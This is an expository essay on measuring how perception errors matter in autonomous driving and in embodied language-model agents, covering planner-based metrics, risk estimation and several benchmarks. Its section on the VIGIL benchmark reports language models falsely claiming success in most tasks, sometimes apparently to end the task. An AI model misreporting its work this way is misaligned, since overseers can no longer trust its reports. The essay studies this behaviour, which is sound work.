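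Counting false alarms can reverse the ranking again. Suppose A reports 10 objects in the path that don't exist and B reports 60, perhaps because its makers set a lower confidence threshold for that region. If each false alarm has a weight above about 76, roughly a thirteenth of the weight of a miss in the path, A is the better detector. Uber's engineers made a judgement of this kind when they added the one-second pause before emergency braking.

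Weighting also makes the score depend on fewer observations. Nearly all of A's loss comes from five misses. If the two detectors were equally good at finding objects in the path, six misses would split five to one, or more unevenly, about one time in five. The difference in recall is based on 400 misses and is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Weights set by judgement

*Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) avoids choosing an exchange rate by sorting objects by their risk of collision and reporting recall separately for each rank. For the two detectors above, a simple version would give recall of 95 and 99 per cent for objects in the path, and 99 and 97 per cent for objects elsewhere. These figures show where each detector is weak, but anyone choosing between the two still has to decide how much one kind of miss matters compared with the other.

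Other metrics combine several factors into one number. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) presents a score that includes how long a system takes to detect an object, and sorts the results into five grades from "insufficient" to "excellent". In three of its published results, the safety score is within 0.03 of plain recall. In a fourth, recall is 0.35 but the safety score is 0.58, which suggests that many missed objects posed little danger. The score is based on the assumption that a car must be aware of every potentially dangerous object to avoid collisions. It covers only perception, so a high grade does not mean the whole car is safe.

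*EPSM* (2025), which proposes a newer safety metric, credits this score with accounting for speed and object type but finds several faults. Some of the score's components overlap, so it partly counts the same thing twice. It cannot evaluate lane detection. It also decides which objects are relevant using a set of formulas for safe distances between vehicles, which does not work best in the situations most critical for safety.

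### Letting a planner decide what matters

Hand-made rules have trouble with context. A parked car five metres away is close, but it is irrelevant to a car driving straight on in the clear lane beside it. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) instead measure how much a planner's plan changes when it is given the detected objects rather than the true ones.

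Their planner is a neural network that divides the area around the car into about 66,000 squares, each 30 centimetres wide. For a series of moments over the next four seconds, it assigns each square a probability that the car will be there. Let P be these probabilities when the planner receives the true objects and Q the probabilities when it receives the detected ones. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

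D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all squares x. Adding up the divergences for all the moments gives the planning KL-divergence, or PKL. It is zero if detection is perfect, and also if the errors make no difference to the plan.

A case with only two possible plans shows how it behaves. On a clear road the planner gives a 90 per cent chance to driving on and 10 per cent to stopping. If the detector then reports a vehicle straight ahead that isn't there, the chances might become 20 and 80 per cent, and the divergence is

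0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.15.

If the imaginary vehicle is in a car park beside the road, the chances might shift only to 88 and 12 per cent. The divergence is then about 0.002, so the error counts for little without anyone having to write a rule about car parks.

To keep the calculation manageable, Philion and colleagues assume that no road user reacts to the others during the four seconds. They trained the planner on more than 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. On new paths, the square it rated most likely was correct only 19 per cent of the time, but was on average 1.27 metres from the car's true position. They claim only that the planner is good enough to rank errors sensibly.

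Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), the dataset's official measure, which gives half its weight to mean average precision and half to the accuracy of properties such as position, size and speed. When they deleted five vehicles from each scene, NDS was nearly the same whether the vehicles were near or far, fast or slow. PKL became much worse when the missing vehicles were close or moving quickly. A leading detector got its worst PKL score when a false detection right in front of the car made the truck ahead appear to be reversing, and the planner predicted that the car would stop. It got its best score when it reported several pedestrians who did not exist, but the car was waiting at a traffic light, so they made no difference.

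To compare the two metrics with human judgement, Philion and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of two-second animations with different simulated errors and asked which was more dangerous. They picked pairs on which the metrics disagreed. Over 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL 79 per cent of the time. Some of their comments suggest that they hadn't understood the task, and a layperson's sense of danger is only an indirect guide to what causes crashes. Still, the result clearly supports considering context.

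### From changed plans to lost utility

PKL treats a large change of plan as a serious error. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, argue that the size of the change is a poor measure of the harm. A car that makes a wide detour around a wrongly perceived cone loses a few seconds, while a car that swerves slightly in the wrong direction may hit a real cone. When a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, a tiny error can switch its path from left to right, which changes the plan considerably but does no harm.

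Li and Yang, who work at the self-driving company QCraft, therefore look inside the planner. Many planners assign a utility U(s, a) to each action a in each possible state of the world s, with large negative values for collisions and smaller ones for discomfort or delay. If the perception system assigns probability q(s) to each state, the expected utility of an action is

EU(q, a) = Σ q(s) U(s, a).

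Let a* be the best action given the true state. Its lead over another action a is EU(q, a*) − EU(q, a). Li and Yang calculate this lead once with the true state and once with the perceived one, and record how far it falls. They do this for every action the planner considers, and the largest fall is the score, which they call TIP after the paper's title. A score of zero means the error did not reduce the lead of a* over any other action, and more negative scores are worse.

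In one of the paper's examples, a car two metres wide approaches a cone. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, and braking hard has a utility of −5. The cone is two to three metres left of the car's centre line, so driving on has a utility of 0, which is 5 points better than braking. But the perception system places the cone within a metre of the centre line, where the car would hit it. Driving on then appears to have a utility of −10, which is 5 points worse than braking. The error lowers the utility of driving on relative to braking by 10 points, so the TIP score is −10.

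In this example, the car brakes for no reason and loses 5 points of utility, half the size of the TIP score. In general, if the planner considers the same actions both times and always picks the best, the utility lost is at most the size of the TIP score. A score near zero therefore means that little utility was lost, but a very negative one may mean only that the planner came close to a bad decision. In one of Li and Yang's simulated scenes, imaginary vehicles on both sides left the car's path almost unchanged. PKL was −0.248 (they reverse its sign so that higher is better), while TIP was −61.654. Whether this error is serious depends on whether the test is meant to measure harm or warn of it.

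Li and Yang also show that failing to detect a nearer obstacle isn't always a worse error. In their example, a car travelling at 14 metres a second fails to detect a stationary obstacle ahead. One version brakes gently for comfort and needs about 30 metres to stop. Under PKL and SDE-APD, a form of average precision that gives extra weight to nearby objects, the error scores worse the closer the obstacle is. Under TIP, it scores worst at 30 metres. At 20 or 25 metres this car would hit the obstacle even if it detected it, but at 30 metres detection would just have prevented the crash. A second version, which brakes harder, needs only about 20 metres to stop.

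In general, a perception error matters only to the extent that correct perception could have reduced the harm. Calculating that reduction must take into account the speed of impact as well as whether the car hits something. At 20 metres, the gentle car could still have reduced its impact speed from 50 to about 22 kilometres an hour by braking at once.

In one recorded case, a slow car was already braking gently behind another vehicle when its detector reported a nonexistent vehicle much closer. The car's path changed little, so PKL was only −0.802, but TIP was −115.42 because the car now had to brake abruptly. Its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, went from −0.72 to −76.4 metres per second cubed, while the typical comfort limit is about −1.

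The choice of metric also affects engineering decisions. When Li and Yang trained a detector over 15 rounds, NDS tended to rise throughout, but PKL and TIP improved little after the seventh. Another of their detectors, which used only one lidar frame at a time, could not measure speed precisely. SDE-APD, which ignores speed errors, ranked it above their regular detector, while NDS, PKL and TIP ranked it below.

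Ten human drivers then compared 258 pairs of scenes and judged which contained the worse perception error. They agreed with TIP over NDS 82 per cent of the time, over SDE-APD 66 per cent, and over PKL 61 per cent. The margin over PKL is modest, and the test again measures opinion about danger.

### Do the scores predict how a car drives?

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They installed 16 lidar detectors in turn in the same simulated car and let it drive 36 busy routes of about 1.5 kilometres each in CARLA. They compared each detector's scores on the logged detections with the car's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. They also counted collisions. The table gives the strength of each correlation, where 1 is perfect.

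| Metric | Driving score | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The last two metrics are simple ones related to PKL. They measure the distance in metres between the plan based on true objects and the plan based on detected objects, one as an average over the plan and the other at its end. Both predicted driving performance less well than ordinary average precision did, and Schreier and colleagues advise against relying on planner-based metrics alone.

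This counts against the argument that context matters but doesn't refute it. Schreier and colleagues used one planner and did not test PKL or TIP themselves. With 16 detectors, the correlation of 0.852 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.95, so the order of the metrics is uncertain. The detectors also came from eight designs, each evaluated at half and full training, so they probably differed in overall quality. Almost any reasonable metric will rank a half-trained detector below a good one. Consequence weights are most useful for comparing detectors like A and B, which are similar overall but make different kinds of mistakes, and the experiment doesn't isolate such pairs.

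Schreier and colleagues found that giving closer objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions from 0.903 to 0.955. Its correlation with the driving score fell, because the weighted metric gives higher scores to defensive cars that complete less of the route. Testers therefore have to decide what a metric should predict before choosing one.

### The risk from a single failure

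PKL and TIP compare perception with ground truth, which is available in testing but not to a car on the road. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate the danger of a failure without ground truth. They designed the method as a run-time safeguard, but its risk measure is also useful for scoring tests.

Suppose that the radar detects a vehicle ahead and the camera does not, and that the car's software trusts the camera. A separate monitor notices the conflict and constructs a plausible alternative scene in which the vehicle exists. A prediction network then generates 1,000 possible futures for the perceived scene and 1,000 for the alternative, keeping the car's plan the same. Each future receives a cost that rises as the car comes closer to a collision. If A is the cost in the perceived scene, B the cost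 in the alternative and θ a threshold for danger, the relative risk is

Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ),

the probability that the alternative is dangerous given that the perceived scene is not.

Antonante and colleagues set θ for each situation so that most futures of the perceived scene fall below it. Dense traffic therefore gets a higher threshold than an empty road. It is not known how the futures of the perceived and alternative scenes correspond, so the software assumes the match that gives the lowest relative risk. If 95 per cent of perceived futures and 3 per cent of alternative ones fall below θ, the relative risk is at least 1 − 0.03/0.95, or about 0.97. The software raises an alarm if this minimum, after an allowance for sampling error, exceeds 0.9.

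The comparison matters because a scene can be dangerous for reasons unrelated to the error. For example, another vehicle may cut in sharply while the software underestimates a distant cyclist's speed. The software has perceived the cut-in correctly, and its error about the cyclist adds almost no danger, so the relative risk is low.

Antonante and colleagues designed 100 scenarios in the nuPlan simulator with missed or imaginary obstacles, wrong speeds, wrong traffic lights and similar failures. The car crashed in 24 of them. The best version of their method raised an alarm in 22 of the 24 crash scenarios and in 5 of the 76 harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86. A method based on the probability of collision scored 0.43, and one that assumes all road users will try to collide scored 0.39 because it raised an alarm in about 94 of the 100 scenarios. Warnings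 came 4.72 seconds before the crash on average, and half came within about three seconds of it.

These results show that the risk calculation is useful when it is given a good alternative scene. However, Antonante and colleagues produced that scene by adding a little random noise to the true state. A real monitor would sometimes miss a conflict or construct the wrong alternative, and they left testing a complete system for later. They also chose the best of several settings using the same 100 scenarios, which probably inflates the result a little.

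### From error rates to the chance of a safe stop

The methods so far assign a penalty to each individual error. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) instead calculates the probability that a car behaves correctly over a whole encounter. It starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each kind of object. One of the paper's matrices is shown below.

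| Label given | Truth: pedestrian | Truth: other object | Truth: nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing there | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The car drives along a row of 65 cells. If there is a pedestrian on the pavement next to cell 57, the car must stop in cell 56; otherwise, it must drive on. At each step the classifier supplies a label, and the car treats it as correct. Generally, the label "pedestrian" makes the car prepare to stop, "other object" makes it slow to a crawl, and "nothing there" makes it speed up. Its speed can change by only one unit per step.

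The car's position and speed at one moment form a state. Suppose that in some state the labels "pedestrian" and "other object" both make the car slow down. If a pedestrian is there, the car slows down with probability 10/15 + 2/15 = 12/15 and speeds up with probability 3/15. Calculating these probabilities for every state produces a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. Standard software can then add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in a correct stop.

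For a car that starts at ten units of speed, the pattern is simple enough to work out by hand. It must receive a label that slows it down in nine successive steps and the correct label in the tenth:

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09.

(The paper prints this result as 0.895, but the product is 0.0895.) With a classifier that recognises pedestrians two times out of three, this car has only a 9 per cent chance of stopping correctly. Slower cars generally do better because they have more time to recover from a wrong label.

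Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's balance between precision and recall. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but it also caused more false alarms, making the car more likely to stop when nobody was there. No single setting gave the highest probability of correct behaviour for each requirement.

A single confusion matrix treats a pedestrian 10 metres away the same as one 80 metres away. A follow-up paper, *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023), builds a separate matrix for each range of distances. It also replaces single-object labels with statements relevant to planning, such as "there is at least one pedestrian". A detector that finds four people in a group of five makes no error by this standard, because the car has to stop either way. Applied to an existing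 detector on nuScenes, the new matrices gave less pessimistic results than the usual kind. The model still assumes that only the car moves and that the car knows exactly where each object is, so it could not represent the woman who walked across the road in Tempe.

### Errors that come in runs

The Markov chain multiplies the error rates of successive steps, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose a camera misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If they are perfectly correlated, so that the camera sees the pedestrian in all three frames or in none, the chance is 0.1, which is a hundred times higher for the same error rate per frame.

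Real systems are likely to fall between the independent and correlated cases. If r is the probability that one miss follows another, the chance of three in a row is 0.1 × r × r. With r = 0.8 this is 0.064, much closer to the correlated case than to the independent one. Misses tend to cluster because their causes, such as low sun, a dark coat or a post in front of a face, last longer than a tenth of a second. Misses can also be correlated across sensors, since thick smoke can impair a camera and a lidar at once.

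Correlation between errors hurts when a car needs only one correct detection, but it can help when the car needs several in a row. If a car must detect a pedestrian in just one frame out of three, its chance of doing so is 99.9 per cent when misses are independent and 90 per cent when they are perfectly correlated. The fast car in the Markov chain, however, needs ten suitable labels in succession. If its classifier chose a label once and kept it, the car would stop correctly whenever that label was "pedestrian", which is two-thirds of the time instead of 9 per cent. Trackers often need consecutive detections too. The one that Schreier and colleagues used passed an object to the planner only after following it for four consecutive frames, so scattered misses could repeatedly delay that step.

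One missed frame may be harmless, while ten in a row may be fatal, so a test must use continuous sequences and record how long each run of errors lasts. It should also weight each run as a whole, because adding up ten small weights would hide the difference. In the scenarios of Antonante and colleagues, some failures last for the full 20 seconds, and others appear at random and persist for at least one second.

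### Whose planner, and whose values

Every planner-based score depends on the planner. Li and Yang accept this and advise comparing only scores that come from the same planner. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* reports that the best choice of detector also depends significantly on the planning and control software behind it. A company testing its own car can see this as an advantage, because it wants to know which errors are dangerous for that car. A public challenge has no natural choice of planner, so it could score each perception system with several, including one that brakes gently and one that brakes hard, and publish the range.

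A planner's blind spots are harder to deal with, because they carry over to the metric. If a planner assumes that nobody crosses the road away from a crosswalk, missing a person who is about to do so may hardly change its plan, so the detector will still score well. In the published version of PKL, the planner receives three map layers and five layers of object positions, one for each of five moments, which show where objects are but not what they are. A detector that labels a pedestrian as a traffic cone would therefore not be penalized, provided the box was in the right place. The planner also receives no input about traffic lights, so this version cannot be used to score the example of the truck carrying traffic lights.

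The weights are value judgements. Driving data cannot determine how many needless emergency stops are as bad as one broken leg. Utility-based metrics still depend on such judgements. Li and Yang describe TIP as free of parameters once the planner's utility function is fixed, but that function contains coefficients for comfort, distance from obstacles, traffic rules and progress, which engineers tuned using road tests and records of human driving. Making the weight of a death infinite doesn't help either, since every system with any chance of killing someone would then have the same infinite loss. The organisers of a challenge can publish their weights and show at what values the ranking changes, as with the figure of 51 for the two detectors. If the ranking is the same for every reasonable weight, disagreement about the weights has no practical effect. Otherwise, the organisers should say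 that the test does not settle which system is better.

High weights also let one rare event dominate the total. Suppose a system fails in one scene out of 1,000, with a harm of 10,000, and causes no other harm. Its expected loss is 10 per scene. A test with 500 randomly chosen scenes has a 61 per cent chance of never producing the failure, which gives a measured loss of zero. If the failure occurs once, the measured loss is 20, twice the true value. Reducing the weight would make the score steadier but understate the danger. A better method is to test the dangerous kind of scene several hundred times, then multiply the measured failure rate by an estimate of how often such scenes occur on the road. Publishing the loss for each kind of scene next to the total would also show readers when a single event accounts for most of it.

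## Separating misperception from bad decisions

A tester must identify an error before deciding how much weight to give it, but a closed-loop test often shows only the outcome. For example, Waymo's recall over flooded roads left open whether the car misjudged the water or its planner accepted too much risk. Better perception would fix the problem only if the car misjudged the water.

### Building imperfect sensing into a test

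Researchers describe imperfect sensing with an observation function,

Z(o | s, a),

which gives the probability that the agent receives observation o after taking action a and arriving in state s. With perfect sensing, every state produces its own unmistakable observation. A tester makes sensing imperfect by changing Z and leaving the world itself alone.

The simplest change is to limit the view. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a grid world covered in fog, where an agent sees only the cells within a radius of three. The grid world also includes occlusion, so walls hide what is behind them, as a parked van hides a pedestrian. The program traces a line from the agent to each cell and reveals the cell only if no wall lies in between.

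Noise alters readings at random, for instance by adding speckle to a camera picture. A false reading is a definite but wrong report. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the example of a robot whose mail sensor is occasionally wrong, which leaves the robot with a wrong belief about whether mail is waiting. Outside the mailroom the sensor always reports "no mail", so the robot must know where it is to interpret the report.

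Delay and dropout affect timing. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour has moved four metres by the time it can use a picture for planning. During a dropout, the sensor delivers nothing new, and the tester chooses whether to give the agent a blank or the last good picture. Repeating the last good picture is the harder test because it looks normal.

### Driving with corrupted sensors

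*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies 12 kinds of camera fault, each at five levels of severity, to 10 real driving clips, producing 600 corrupted clips. Each one lines up with its original pixel by pixel, so a developer can see exactly what the fault changed. The clips are recordings, however, and test only perception.

*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) also benchmarks the planned path. It applies the same faults to cameras and lidar, then measures how far the plan deviates from a reference path and how often it would lead to a collision. Both scores are percentages of the result on clean data, so 100 per cent means that the faults made no difference. Driving systems built on language models scored between 100 and 200 per cent on both measures. The paper takes this to confirm that they are safe under sensor corruption, although 200 per cent would mean twice as many collisions as on clean data.

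One of these systems, OpenEMMA, scored below 100 per cent on collisions. According to the paper, it already collided so often on clean data that corruption could hardly make it worse. Suppose that under corruption one car's collision rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent while another's falls from 20 to 19 per cent. Their relative scores are 200 and 95 per cent, so the car that collides almost ten times as often looks more robust. Benchmark results therefore have to include absolute rates as well.

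The paper attributes the weak results of OpenEMMA and DriveVLM to reasoning in several written steps, where an early misreading can carry over into later ones. To check this, researchers could give both systems a correct description of the scene and see whether their plans improve.

A system can also become more robust to corrupted information without seeing any better. The model in *PriorEye* (2026) uses stored visual information about places. When the researchers corrupted its visual information, a version with one memory lost 19.6 per cent of its driving performance, while a version with a second, persistent memory lost 6.8 per cent. The version with two memories coped by ignoring the misleading information and shifting nearly all its attention, 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, to the persistent memory.

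### What the driving score leaves out

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) uses a closed loop. It replays each route in the CARLA simulator with a faulty camera, with faulty lidar, and with both. The result is CARLA's official driving score:

driving score = share of route completed × infraction score.

The infraction score starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. A car that brakes for an imaginary obstacle and completes only 60 per cent of the route scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A car that finishes the route but runs enough red lights to lower its infraction score to 0.6 also scores 0.6. Publishing route completion and the infraction score separately would distinguish these cars, but it would not show whether the second car failed to detect the red lights or detected them and drove on.

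Scores based on reaching a goal can also count a correct decision as a failure. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) demonstrates this with gaps that are too narrow to pass, where an agent that correctly stops doesn't reach the goal. The paper includes these gaps so that an agent can't do well by driving into every gap.

### Substituting better information

To separate the two faults, a tester can run the same agent twice, once on sensor data and once on the true state, and compare it with a reference policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a fair reference policy receives exactly the same sensor data as the agent. The tester can also calculate the best belief that the sensor data allow and give it to the agent. Here are some invented scores out of 100:

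| Who decides | Information | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Sensor data | 70 |
| Agent | Best belief that the same data allow | 74 |
| Agent | True state | 79 |
| Reference policy | Same sensor data | 90 |
| Reference policy | True state | 98 |

The agent gains 9 points when given the true state but still scores 19 points less than the reference policy does with the same information, so its decisions must account for those 19 points. On sensor data, it trails the reference policy by 20 points. Giving it the best available belief recovers the 4 points it loses by misreading the data. It loses the other 16 by acting badly on a good belief. No agent with only these sensors can gain the last 8 points, from 90 to 98, so a tester who compared the agent with a reference policy that knew the true state would wrongly blame the agent for them.

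True-state substitution is easy in a car with a separate planner, because the tester can replace the detected objects with the true ones. Philion and colleagues do this for one plan at a time. Running a whole encounter twice, once with each set of objects, extends the comparison to everything that follows. If a network maps images directly to a path, the tester has nowhere to insert the true objects. The nearest equivalent is to run the network on the same routes with clean and corrupted images.

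*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) does this for five driving models on ten routes, using heavy noise. It also tests a method that adjusts the models while they drive, which raised all five driving scores. When several configurations were available, the researchers reported the one with the highest score, which probably overstates the method's benefit. Clean pictures also omit part of the true state, such as a pedestrian behind a van.

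Two recent papers instead give the language model a belief. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a model moves through a partly hidden grid, and every prompt includes a map of all the free and blocked cells found so far. If the model walks into a known wall, the reason can't be that it had to remember the wall. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes a separate program that updates the belief's probabilities by Bayes' rule. The language model never receives the raw history of observations and only has to choose actions.

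### STOCKTAKE

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is the fullest test with a fair reference policy. It puts a language model in charge of restocking for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. A model that detects a problem early can therefore deal with it cheaply.

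The difficulty comes from six hidden factors: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each switches at random between normal and stressed conditions and affects a weekly dashboard. Ships wait about one day at a clear port and 16 at a congested one, with some random variation. The supplier's scorecard always reads one grade too high, and a false alarm at the canal produces the same reading as the first week of a real closure. The model's orders don't affect the hidden factors, so Deb and Krishnan could fix 50 histories in advance and give every decision maker the same ones.

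They compare each model with two reference policies. The simple one ignores the warning signs and orders enough each week to bring the stock, including goods in transit, up to about 93 units. The other uses a Bayes filter, which keeps a probability for every possible condition of each factor. Each week the filter predicts how the factor may have changed and corrects the prediction with the new reading. The policy then samples about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in each, and takes the cheapest. The model's skill score is

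skill = (cost of simple policy − cost of model) / (cost of simple policy − cost of filter policy).

A score of 0 means that the model did only as well as the simple policy, and a score of 1 means that it matched the filter policy. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. In one history, the simple policy cost $9,101, the filter policy cost $6,932 on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, so its skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

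The model must also explain every order in writing, and a second language model identifies the factors cited as current problems. Deb and Krishnan use the results to calculate the detection lag, the number of weeks between the start of a stressed period and the first mention of the factor responsible. They also report a "knowing-doing rate", the share of correctly diagnosed stressed weeks in which the importer still ran short of stock.

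| Model | Stressed periods detected | Mean lag (weeks) | Skill | Diagnosed weeks with a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models named the problems about equally well, but two spent more than a policy that ignored the warning signs. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail on this task mainly because of how they act, not what they perceive.

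The models made opposite mistakes. In one history with a long port blockage, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the congestion at once but cut back its sea orders and counted goods stuck behind the blockage as available stock. It finished with four weeks of empty shelves, which cost between $660 and $823 per week. The filter policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived when the port cleared. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in goods, and ordered 80 units on top of 117 already in transit, although weekly demand was about 20. Its skill in that history was −1.45.

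The knowing-doing rate is hard to interpret on its own. For every model, shortages were more common in the weeks it diagnosed than in the stressed weeks it missed (34 per cent against 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5). Deb and Krishnan explain that a week bad enough to notice is also bad enough to empty the shelves. A shortage may also come from an order placed weeks earlier. A model can also avoid shortages by buying far too much, which explains how the two models with the lowest skill could have some of the lowest rates.

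The table also separates perceiving from acting less cleanly than it appears to. A model gets credit for naming the port even if it badly misjudges how long the blockage will last, and Claude Sonnet 5's mistake about the trapped goods could well be a misjudgment of this kind. None of the published measures penalizes false alarms in calm weeks, so a model that named all six factors every week would have perfect detection and no lag. The two weakest models had the shortest lags and seem to have overspent, as one would expect if they raised too many false alarms. Finally, the filter uses the exact probabilities that drive the simulation, while the models receive only a description in words, so some of their shortfall in skill may come from less accurate beliefs.

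The scores don't show how cars behave, but much of the method would work for them. A tester can fix the depth of the water or the position of a hidden pedestrian in advance and give every car the same encounter. This is harder with other drivers, because they react to what the car does. An exact Bayes filter is possible in STOCKTAKE because the six factors are small and independent. A whole street has far too many unknowns, so a tester would have to stage encounters with only two or three unknowns. The simple policy could be to always slow to a fixed speed in heavy rain. Many cars also log the objects they track and the probabilities they assign, so a tester doesn't have to infer their beliefs from written explanations, as they would with a language model.

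### Looking, remembering and interpreting

An agent with a narrow view has to decide where to look, remember what it saw and combine these partial views. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder et al., 2026) isolates these skills using pictures of handwritten digits, which current models recognise easily. The model sees one square of the picture at a time, covering less than a tenth of a single digit's image, and moves the square up, down, left or right until it decides to answer. It has up to 36 steps for one digit and 78 for two digits side by side.

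Ten models each attempted 100 pictures of each kind. The best, Gemini-3.7-Flash, identified 98 per cent of single digits when it saw the whole picture and 75 per cent when it had to look piece by piece. For two digits, its accuracy fell from 97 to 47 per cent. Claude-5-Sonnet's accuracy fell from 94 to 23 per cent on one digit and from 90 per cent to zero on two.

Stopping too early was one cause. In 323 of 1,600 attempts at two digits, Toh and colleagues found that the model answered with only one. In 238 of these it had not seen any part of the other digit's image, and the models typically used only about 15 of their 78 steps. Another cause was a failure to revise beliefs. The researchers checked 39 attempts by Gemini-3.7-Flash. The model had recorded a wrong digit in 17 of them and kept it in its final answer in 15 of those.

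To separate where the model looked from how it interpreted what it saw, Toh and colleagues had it answer twice from the same glimpses. In each original run, it saw only the current glimpse and its own written notes. In the replay, it saw one picture in which a program had pasted all the glimpses from that run into their correct places. The table shows the results for two digits.

| Model | Share of the digits' strokes seen | Correct from glimpses and notes | Correct from assembled picture | Correct from whole picture |
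|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-5-Fable | 82% | 18% | 69% | 89% |
| Claude-5-Opus | 81% | 13% | 67% | 91% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 61% | 6% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 44% | 0% | 4% | 62% |

The two Claude models had looked in most of the right places but failed to combine what they saw. Assembling the glimpses for them raised their scores by more than 50 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Terra gained almost nothing, probably because it had seen less than half of the strokes and had trouble with two digits even in the whole picture. This replay is a good template for driving tests. A tester could take the sensor readings a car received, combine them correctly, and check whether the car's planner would then have acted differently.

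*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can spot household hazards, such as paper beside a stove or a knife within a child's reach. A model explores a simulated home through a first-person camera and has 20 steps to report hazards. The benchmark has 1,000 inspections with 3,000 hazards in total. The best existing model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, reached an F1 score of 34.7 per cent, while a human inspector reached 98.0 per cent on a sample of 50 inspections.

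Most models missed far more than they wrongly reported. GLM-5V-Turbo had a precision of 58.9 per cent but a recall of only 17.8 per cent. Objects that could fall were especially hard to find, and no existing model found more than 14.5 per cent of them.

Yao and colleagues also restricted the models' movements. When GPT-5.5 could turn but not walk, its F1 score fell only from 30.8 to 28.4 per cent, so walking had helped it little. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's score fell further, from 34.7 to 22.8 per cent. Yao and colleagues conclude that the main problem is recognising hazards. Their results fit this, but a model may fail to recognise a hazard either because it doesn't detect the knife or because it detects the knife but doesn't classify it as dangerous. Giving the model a correct list of the objects and their positions would separate these two faults.

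### Finishing a task and knowing it

An agent can also change the world correctly and misjudge the result. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, test this with VIGIL, a set of 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. The agent sees only through a first-person camera and gets no message about whether an action worked. It has to end each task with a report, such as "success", or "on" if the task was to check a lamp. VIGIL produces two scores:

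W = share of tasks that end with the world in the required state,

B = share of tasks that also end with a correct report.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had nearly the same W, 40.4 and 39.9 per cent, but their B scores were 37.1 and 17.4 per cent. InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 399 tasks, but in 201 of them it ran out of steps without reporting, mostly because it kept moving. Other models reported too readily. GPT-5.4 made false reports in 54.0 per cent of all tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9 per cent.

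Depending on the model, 65 to 88 per cent of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the models misjudged the situation or used the report to end the task. Giving the models the true state in text would help here too. If a model reads that the lamp is off and still reports success, misperception isn't the cause.

VIGIL did test a smaller improvement in information, telling the agent when an object was too far away to touch and when its path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's W rose by 13.9 percentage points and its B by 13.0. For Claude Sonnet 4, false reports fell by 23.0 points, but tasks without any report rose by 8.5 points and B by only 0.9. The added information helped Gemini finish and correctly report more tasks, while Claude mostly made fewer false reports, with little gain in correct ones. Later studies can easily miss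 this difference. *EmbodiExp* (2026), for example, uses VIGIL's tasks but publishes only W.

### A noisy grid with penalties

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines several defects in one game. A language model must collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. Up to 20 per cent of what it sees is wrong, up to 10 per cent of its moves fail, and the rules change during play. It can use energy to see further or to reveal hidden cells, and it loses points for touching hazards.

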